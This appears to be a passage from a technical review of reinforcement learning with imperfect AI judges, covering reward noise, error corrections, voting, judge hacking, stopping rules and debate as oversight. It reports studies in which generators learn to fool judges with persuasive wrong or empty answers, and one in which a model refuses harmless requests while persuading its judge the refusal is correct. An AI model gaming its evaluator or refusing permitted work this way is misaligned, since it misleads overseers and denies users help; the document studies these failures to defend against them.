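*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Rad and colleagues, proving that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue that the two results are compatible. The experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, and random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. The experiments also left out clipping, a limit on how much one update can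 change the model, and restoring it recovered about six points. Since real training runs are limited in length and many use a KL penalty, developers should expect random errors to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Models also differ in how much noise they can withstand. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were inverted, although J was still 0.4.

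Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar divide. For a chosen share of questions, they replaced the correct answer in the key with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key's answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a clean key. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse once 50% or more were wrong.

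J can be positive even when 70% of the answer key is wrong. A correct answer passes on 30% of the questions, while a wrong answer passes only if it matches a wrong key. If each wrong key is the most frequent mistake on its question, and that mistake makes up 20% of wrong answers, then 14% of wrong answers pass and J across the whole training set is 0.16. Each wrong key always rewards the same mistake, though, so these errors are not random. Llama learned the wrong keys almost as quickly as the right ones, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as memorisation. A small Llama model did learn with a 70% wrong key after they trained it on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning.

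The effect of errors also depends on how they are spread. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that inverting all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within two points of clean training, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because individual flips create differences within groups that should have none. If all eight answers in a group are correct, a perfect judge accepts them all and the group has no effect on training. Inverting the whole group produces eight rejections, which also have no effect. But if the judge rejects only one of the eight, that answer gets a standardised value of −2.6 and the other seven get +0.4, so the update pushes hard against a correct answer. These pushes cancel out over many groups, but a finite training run may not include enough groups for them to cancel fully.

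One well-known result appears to contradict the prediction for a J of zero. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on a newer competition. Qwen may have seen the benchmark before, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given only the first 60% of their text. Another proposed explanation is that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the results on the newer competition give little reason to think that random rewards taught the model much mathematics.

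### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If developers know a judge's error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction:

corrected reward = (verdict − false acceptance rate) / J

For the example judge, an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.4 and a rejection becomes (0 − 0.3) / 0.5 = −0.6. The averages are then the ones a perfect judge would give:

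- correct output: 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 1
- wrong output: 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × (−0.6) = 0

Dividing by J does not make individual rewards more reliable. It doubles the average difference between correct and wrong outputs, from 0.5 to 1, but it also doubles the standard deviation of the rewards, from 0.4 to 0.8 for correct outputs and from about 0.46 to 0.92 for wrong ones. If a weaker judge accepts 55% of correct outputs and 45% of wrong ones, J is 0.1, so an acceptance becomes 5.5 and a rejection becomes −4.5. The variance is then roughly 30 to 40 times as large as with the example judge, so the developers need about 30 to 40 times as many verdicts for an equally precise average.

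A small J also makes the correction sensitive to errors in the estimated rates. Cai and colleagues deliberately gave it wrong values and found that it still worked when they underestimated the noise but did worse when they overestimated it, because overestimating makes the divisor too small.

Their second method, the forward correction, avoids the division and needs only the false rejection rate. It gives each accepted output a weight equal to that rate, and each rejected output a weight equal to that rate minus one. For the example judge, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Correct outputs then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.5, so the generator learns by moving away from wrong outputs. In the tests with deliberately wrong rates, this method's results hardly changed.

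Standard GRPO cancels both corrections. If the judge accepts two outputs in a group of four, the raw rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standardised values are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The backward-corrected rewards are 1.4, 1.4, −0.6 and −0.6, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, so they give the same standardised values. The forward correction subtracts 0.8 from every verdict, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

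Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values directly, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. With the forward correction, they don't subtract the group's mean either. In standard GRPO, a group in which the judge rejects everything has no effect, but under the forward correction every output in it gets −0.8. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant from all rewards doesn't change the average direction of learning in the basic theory. It can still make a difference in small groups with clipping and a KL penalty. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from the different normalisation rather than from knowing the judge's error rates.

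In experiments with artificial noise, with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 20%, both corrections brought the average score on six mathematics benchmarks close to that of training on clean rewards. They also prevented damage to other abilities. Training on uncorrected noisy rewards cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a school science test from 73.9% to 43.9%, but with either correction it stayed at about 74%.

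In a harder test, the false rejection rate was 5% for answers in some formats and 45% for others, while the false acceptance rate was 20% for all of them. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, depending on the format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Rad and colleagues' model had improved at a lower J of 0.3, so a positive J evidently doesn't guarantee improvement when the errors depend on an answer's format.

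### Appeals against rejections

The forward correction requires an estimate of the false rejection rate, which Cai and colleagues obtain during training by having a second judge review some rejections. The main judge is a program that compares the final answer with the answer key. It is fast and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected format. At each training step, the software sends a random 10% of the rejected answers to the second judge, TinyV, a small language model trained to check answers.

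Suppose the program accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. TinyV reviews 60 of the rejections and overturns 12, which suggests about 120 false rejections among all 600. If all 400 accepted answers are correct, there are about 520 correct answers, and the false rejection rate is 120/520, or about 23%. The software smooths this estimate over successive steps, so it can follow gradual changes in the rate.

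The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in percent.

| Generator | Before training | Program only | AI judge only | Program with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
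| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals with the forward correction beat the program alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. These gains are modest, since the reported uncertainty on some of the averages is about one point. The gains were less consistent when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, and two of the four models did slightly worse than with the program alone. The procedure takes little computation. For the smallest Qwen model, it took 8,255 calls to TinyV, which overturned 27% of the rejections it reviewed.

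Appeals without the correction did worse than the program alone for three of the four models, even though they restored rewards to answers that TinyV marked correct. TinyV's mistakes may be part of the reason. Each one turns a correct rejection into a false acceptance, and the program alone makes few false acceptances.

Training on an AI judge's verdicts alone did worse still, leaving Llama performing worse than before training. Gupta and Joshi report that an AI judge in Cai and colleagues' work accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.5. If the judge's error rates were similar in training, purely random errors should have slowed Llama's learning without making it worse. Its decline suggests that some of the judge's errors were consistent.

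Neither correction was designed for consistent errors. Each uses one average error rate for all correct outputs or all wrong ones, so it can't account for the difference between a wrong output the judge usually accepts and one it always rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed on answer keys containing the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Nobody had tested either method against false acceptances that a generator can learn to trigger.

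### Asking the same judge again

Repeated verdicts reduce random error without any estimate of the error rates. The simplest method is to average them, as Kenton and Janzer's team did when they rewarded the generator with the share of eight votes in its favour. The example judge still gives a correct output 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so J remains 0.5, but the rewards vary less. With eight independent votes, the standard deviation of a correct output's reward falls from 0.4 to 0.14.

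Averaging works especially well with GRPO because it reduces the scatter in the rewards, which makes σ smaller. If half the outputs are correct, a single verdict per output gives a standardised difference between correct and wrong outputs of about 1.0. Averaging eight verdicts raises it to 1.7, and a perfect judge would give 2.0. With unlimited verdicts, every correct output would get a reward of exactly 0.8 and every wrong one exactly 0.3, which standardise to the same values as a perfect judge's rewards. Averaging can therefore remove the entire effect of random error, but it requires more calls to the judge.

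A majority vote combines the repeated verdicts into a single acceptance or rejection. With nine votes, the example judge's false acceptance rate falls to about 10% and its acceptance rate for correct outputs rises from 80% to 98%, so J rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

Majority voting reduces errors only on outputs that the judge gets right more often than not. It pushes acceptance rates above 50% towards 100% and rates below 50% towards zero. If the judge accepts a type of wrong output 60% of the time, a majority of nine votes accepts it about 73% of the time. Voting also increases errors on correct outputs that the judge tends to misunderstand, such as solutions in uncommon notation. If the judge accepts these 45% of the time, a majority of nine accepts them only about 38% of the time.

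Voting can therefore make a judge's overall error rate worse. Suppose the example judge's 30% false acceptance rate is an average over two equally common kinds of wrong output, one that it never accepts and one that it accepts 60% of the time. A majority vote of nine verdicts still never accepts the first kind, but it accepts the second 73% of the time, so the overall rate rises from 30% to about 37%. The verdicts are more repeatable, and the generator is rewarded more consistently for the second kind of mistake.

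The threshold matters too. A strict judge might accept 40% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.3. Requiring five acceptances out of nine would lower J slightly, to about 0.27, because the majority would reject most correct outputs. Requiring only three would raise it to about 0.72. Choosing the right threshold takes some knowledge of the error rates, so averaging has the advantage of not needing one.

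### Error rates that move

These calculations treat the judge's error rates as fixed, but each rate is an average over the outputs the generator currently writes. In the example with two kinds of mistake, the kind the judge accepts 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6. If half of all outputs are correct, the group's average is only 0.55, so training at first reinforces this mistake along with the correct answers. As the other kind of mistake disappears, the false acceptance rate climbs from 30% towards 60% and J falls from 0.5 towards 0.2, although the judge hasn't changed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which the reward from an unchanging judge keeps rising while the share of correct outputs falls.

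## How a model learns to exploit a judge's consistent errors

The generator controls many of the features that trigger a judge's errors, such as tone, length and which steps to show. If the judge tends to accept wrong answers that have a certain feature, training makes that feature more common, so the false acceptance rate rises and J falls. In this process, called judge hacking, the generator learns to get approved by exploiting the judge's consistent errors instead of by being right. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since random sampling produces the feature and the rewards reinforce it.

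*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model (a network trained to predict how people would rate a response) that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The model being trained apologised more and more until the training run collapsed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a more reliable one.

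### Reward rises while accuracy falls

Suppose the generator makes two kinds of mistake: plain ones, and persuasive ones that read better than many correct answers. The judge accepts 80% of correct answers, 15% of plain mistakes and 90% of persuasive mistakes. At the start, 50% of answers are correct, 40% are plain mistakes and 10% are persuasive mistakes. The judge therefore accepts 30% of wrong answers overall and J is 0.5, as for the example judge in earlier sections. Suppose also that the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks at a rate equal to that kind's average reward minus the average reward for all answers.

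| | Start | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 74% | 40% |
| Plain mistakes | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Persuasive mistakes | 10% | 22% | 60% |
| Average reward | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 78% | 90% |
| J | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

At first, correct answers and persuasive mistakes both replace plain mistakes, so accuracy rises. Once the plain mistakes are nearly gone, the average reward reaches 0.80, which is what a correct answer earns. From then on, only persuasive mistakes earn more than average, and they replace correct answers. Accuracy peaks when J reaches zero. It falls more slowly than it rose, because the judge prefers persuasive mistakes to correct answers by only 10 points, but prefers correct answers to plain mistakes by 65. The average reward increases throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the decline in accuracy.

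Accuracy falls here because the judge accepts persuasive mistakes more often than correct answers. If it accepted those mistakes only 60% of the time, and correct answers more often than that, training would eventually favor correct answers, provided the generator could produce them. On a problem the generator never solves, training can only replace one mistake with a more persuasive one.

### Which weakness the generator finds first

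A weakness in the judge has no effect on training until the generator produces an output that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore multiplies how often the generator produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, both of which developers can measure before training. With 256 outputs per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of outputs and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. The paper calls this number the pattern's exposure.

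In one experiment, researchers studied 14 patterns of empty answer, meaning text that contains no real solution but that some judges accept. Their generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such answers, so they first fine-tuned it to produce each pattern at a chosen rate. They then ran 36 training runs against seven judges. The generator exploited the judge in 12 runs, and each time it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. Exposure combines how often the generator writes a pattern with how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The judge's false acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first exploited pattern in only six of the 12 runs, and the generator's rate of writing each pattern alone in two. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

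Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 fine-tuned runs on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. On a hard problem, an empty answer is often the only one in its group that the judge accepts, so standardising the rewards strongly reinforces it. An accepted empty answer counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

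These results are better evidence of the order in which a generator finds weaknesses than of how often it finds them. Without the extra fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The method also requires a list of patterns to test, which is hard to write when the exploited outputs look like ordinary mistakes.

### Judge capability and the pace of hacking

The mistakes looked ordinary in an October 2026 study, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026). Wang tested two explanations for how quickly and how far a generator learns to fool its judge: how far the judge's ability exceeds the generator's, and how well the judge itself can tell right from wrong.

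Wang trained two small Qwen generators on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight judges, in 12 generator-judge pairings over 42 runs. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The table shows results for six of the pairings, before training and after 150 steps, on 200 problems not used in training.

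| Generator | Judge | Correct answers | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

No pairing gained more than four points of accuracy at any stage, averaged over repeated runs. Training on the correct answers instead raised the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges probably caused its lack of progress. The smaller generator made no clear progress even with the correct answers, but it didn't collapse either, so the judge caused its fall to 2%.

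J shrank in both the strong and the weak pairings. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. With the smaller generator, the 7B Qwen judge initially accepted 16% of wrong answers, for a J of 0.64. Late in training it accepted 47%, so J could not exceed 0.53 even if the judge accepted every correct answer. The 1.5B judge's false acceptance rate rose from 45% to 99%, which reduced J from 0.35 to almost zero.

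Most of the wrong solutions the judge accepted were fluent and contained an ordinary error. In one, every step was right until the generator added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Among 220 outputs counted as false acceptances, 127 set up the problem incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. In most pairings, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't, so a length limit would not have helped.

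Judges that were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones at the start were fooled less by the end, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the smaller generator, the 7B Qwen judge's false acceptance rate rose 37% of the way from its starting value to 100%, compared with 67% for an 8B Llama judge and 85% for a 7B OLMo judge.

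The evidence on how quickly a generator learns to fool its judge is weaker. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B generator than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B generator, yet the smaller generator got halfway to fooling its judge completely in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger one. This contradicts the idea that the lead determines the speed, but Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved almost as many problems as the generator did. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the generator, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

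A judge's accuracy before training can also be a poor guide to how easily a model will exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted more empty answers. On hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

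### Judges that reason

Letting the judge reason before it gives a score seems a natural remedy. In March 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, tested it on general user requests, which have no answer key. The researchers had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9 as a gold standard, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. They then trained three generators against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the generators' responses to 1,000 new requests.

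Every generator trained against a judge that scored without reasoning ended up hacking it. The generators' scores from the training judge climbed, mostly to the maximum, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested with the largest judge and one generator. Detailed scoring criteria written by the gold-standard judge also failed to prevent it.

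Generators trained against the 4B and 8B judges that reasoned also earned rising scores from the gold-standard judge, slowly until 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, but at least one of them had learned to mislead the judge. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from this generator, which was based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that persuaded the judge the refusal was correct. The gold-standard judge still missed this after the researchers had repeatedly changed its instructions to warn against it. The same generator scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

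The small judges learned by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, so they may have inherited its weaknesses. Generators trained against two reasoning judges that had not done this imitation also learned to hack, but they did not earn high scores from the gold-standard judge. Imitation can't fully explain the high scores, though, because the outputs that fooled the gold-standard judge also fooled GPT-4.1.

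Agreement with the gold standard on ordinary responses did not predict which judges would fail in this way. On a scale where 100 is perfect, agreement was 89.7 for the 14B judge, which scored with detailed criteria but no reasoning, and 85.9 for the 4B reasoning judge. Training against either judge did not improve the responses: gold-standard scores fell with the 14B judge and rose with the 4B judge only because the responses fooled both it and the gold-standard judge.

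### A limit on the gap between apparent and real success

A judge can overstate a generator's success only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, turns this into a formula. If a share x of answers is correct, the gap between the share accepted and the share correct is

gap = (false acceptance rate) × (1 − x) − (false rejection rate) × x

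The gap is largest, at 1 − x, when the judge accepts everything. A generator that is right 20% of the time can appear up to 80 percentage points better than it is, while one that is right 90% of the time can appear at most 10 points better.

In the July 2026 study, each model generated answers to GSM8K problems and also judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training compared pairs of answers and made the accepted one more likely than the rejected one. Zhou told the models to answer without extended reasoning to keep their accuracy low. The 4B Qwen3 model initially accepted 72% of its answers, although only 21% were correct. After training, it accepted 94%, and 20% were correct. In one of the three runs, its J as a judge fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

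| Setting | Correct before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B model with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B model, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The limit follows from the definitions, so the experiments don't test it, but they do show that training can bring the gap close to it. The table calculates the limit from accuracy before training, so it is guaranteed to hold only if accuracy doesn't fall. In Wang's worst pairing, accuracy started at 33%, for a limit of 67 points. By the end of training, the judge accepted 100% of answers and only 2% were correct, a gap of 98 points. Developers can therefore use the limit based on starting accuracy only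 as an estimate of their exposure.

The persuasive mistakes also worked on judges that were not used in training. A Gemma judge's false acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%, and a 14B Qwen judge's rose from 57% to 77%. When three judges from different companies all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the best of three runs. When Zhou used that unanimous verdict as the reward, the generator learned to satisfy all three judges, and their joint false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%.

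The judge's false acceptance rate fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. Only telling it to solve the problem for itself had left the rate at 72%. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, and a match between their answers earned the reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during the audit.

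This remedy needs a judge that can solve the task. The judge in these tests solved 93% of the problems. On programming tasks that a 1.7B judge mostly couldn't solve, having the judge write its own solution first slightly widened the gap. The remedy also relies on short answers that either match or don't. It is therefore of little use for research plans, or for long proofs that the judge couldn't produce itself.

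### Deciding when to stop

If accuracy rises before it falls, developers need ground truth to identify the peak and stop training there. Kenton and colleagues, whose generator lost accuracy when they trained it on a judge's verdicts without a critic, make this point and add that training past the peak is harmful. The judge's verdicts can't identify the peak because the acceptance rate keeps rising after accuracy peaks.

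In *EvalStop* (2026), stopping every run at a fixed point cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were hacking the reward, because the loss also levels off in healthy runs. A rule based on a separate evaluation of the model did better, as 98.3% of the runs it flagged were hacking the reward and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones.

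Such a rule depends on the separate evaluation being right. A stronger judge would have worked as that evaluation for the generators Liu and colleagues trained against non-reasoning judges, because its scores began to fall. For the generators trained against reasoning judges, the stronger judge's scores kept rising, so the rule would have let training continue. The sudden acceleration after hundreds of slow steps was a reason to read some outputs, and reading them was enough to expose the problem. The arithmetic slips in Wang's experiments would be much harder to spot by reading.

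Even a reliable alarm for judge hacking wouldn't necessarily go off at the best time to stop training. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the model was already fooling the judge substantially before accuracy on the training problems peaked. In one pairing this began around step 22, while accuracy rose from 51% to a peak of 74% near step 90. Most of that rise came from the model's random samples settling on the answer that was already most likely. When the model always gave its most likely answer, accuracy improved by no more than three points. Stopping early would therefore have sacrificed far more accuracy for a user who takes a single random sample than for one who takes the most likely answer.

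Accuracy barely changed in Zhou's main experiment, so stopping training earlier would only have left the wrong answers less convincing. The formula, which multiplies the false acceptance rate by the share of wrong answers, is more useful before training, when developers can use it to decide which tasks to monitor most closely. For the 4B model, the product is 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. Tasks with a higher product were generally more vulnerable in Zhou's tests.

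Stopping at a step chosen from an earlier run is risky because the onset of judge hacking varies between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs that differed only in their random seed led to judge hacking. *SimHack* (2026) predicts a distribution of onset times from several smaller runs, with an error of 11.3% for the median onset. It does so for programming tasks where hacking is already detectable, so it doesn't remove the need to recognise hacking.

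Some warning signs require no labels. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each update, grew when the generator began to hack its judge. The paper cautions that this sign can be misleading for some reward functions.

Using a small set of trusted answers is more direct. Developers can hide these answers from the judge, periodically measure the model's accuracy on them, and stop training if accuracy falls while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising. They can also show the judge some of the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), providing the correct answer for 10% of the training questions kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly.

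The number of problems with trusted answers limits how early developers can detect a fall in accuracy. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 74%, the standard error is about three points, so a drop of four points could easily be chance. Halving the standard error would take 800 problems.

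## Whether a critic makes an AI judge more accurate

A small set of trusted answers can reveal that a generator is fooling its judge, but it doesn't correct the judge's other verdicts. A critic might correct them by pointing out something the judge would otherwise have missed. Most experiments on this question test single verdicts, without any training.

### What a critique has to add

The example judge accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.5. If it simply follows a critic that objects to 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, it accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and J rises to 0.8. If the critic objects to only 70% of wrong outputs and to 20% of correct ones, following it leaves J at 0.5, because the critic is no better than the judge alone.

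Following the critic is also risky, because a critic that objects to everything would lead the judge to reject everything, and J would fall to zero. To benefit from such a critic, the judge has to check each objection and keep only the valid ones. This is feasible when checking a fault is easier than finding it. For example, a programmer may never think of the input that breaks a program, but can check it once someone names it.

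Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to make a judge more accurate. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer, and the judge must verify the critique rather than accept and summarise it.

One of their programming problems illustrates both conditions. The task is to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The generator's program ruled out totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples printed in the problem and passed the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three points and a total of three, a case neither debater had tested. The program built a tree with a total of five, so the judge rejected it.

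### Judges that could not see the text

The early successes came from experiments in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, which were typically around 7,000 tokens long. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended opposite answers for three rounds. The judge read their arguments but not the story. Software marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only marked quotations.

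AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% unaided, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60% in the same three conditions. An AI judge that could read the whole story scored about 92%.

The judge's accuracy seems to have depended mostly on the quotations. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and it was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

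Debate also seems to have changed the kind of error the judge made. Taking the majority of several verdicts on the same transcript raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Majority voting removes only random errors, so the judge's errors in consultancy were probably more consistent. Making the models more persuasive, by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one, raised the judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy.

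Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results extended to tasks without hidden text. On three reading tasks, debate again made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was alone, though giving the judge the article worked better still. Results were mixed on five text tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, including mathematics, logic and science questions. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater, debate helped a GPT-3.5 judge slightly, and the difference for a Gemini 1.0 Pro judge could have been chance. The small model Gemma 7B judged worse with a debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was no weaker than the debaters because it was the same model.

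Debate did beat consultancy on these tasks, but the consultants were defending assigned answers, which makes for an easy baseline.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the judge lacked. A judge that hasn't seen a passage needs little skill to use it once a debater quotes it, but a judge that reasons poorly may need the ability it lacks to decide which debater is right. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

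### When the judge sees the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything, but their critic was free to agree with the generator. After the generator answered, the critic stated its position and reasons. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and the judge ruled on the answer. In consultancy, the generator spent those rounds defending its answer. Two shorter formats had no speeches, so the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with one critique.

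The May 2026 paper covers programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In every pairing, the debater could solve more of them than the judge, by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points in programming and 32 to 50 points on the puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds competition mathematics. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for acceptances and rejections.

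| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
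| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the May paper, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings. The puzzle results are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. The 95% interval for the Opus gain runs from 6 to 26 points. The other two pairings, gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen models, showed no detectable gain. Elasky and colleagues calculate that their experiment would probably have detected a gain larger than three to five points.

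In mathematics, debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing and for gpt-oss. With gpt-oss, though, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, so debate came out ahead only because consultancy had made the judge worse. Elasky and colleagues report, from reading transcripts, that consultancy with the less capable models led judges to agree with wrong answers much more often. Adding one critique raised macro-F1 by more than three points over judging the answer alone in four of the eight settings.

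Julian Michael, the lead author of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, objected that macro-F1 could favour debate just because judges accept fewer answers after a debate than after consultancy. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would score. On the programming problems with the larger Qwen pairing, random verdicts would have gained about one point, while the judge gained 14. J also rose significantly in all five settings where debate had beaten consultancy.

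Michael's concern still partly applies in mathematics. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 rose by similar amounts in programming (14 points) and mathematics (about 15), but J rose by about 0.29 in programming and only 0.13 in mathematics.

### Which errors the critic removed

Debate mostly reduced false acceptances. Elasky and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all verdicts. Dividing false acceptances by the share of answers that were wrong, and false rejections by the share that were correct, gives approximate error rates. The arrows go from consultancy to full debate. The last column shows how often the judge did some of its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

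| Debater / judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
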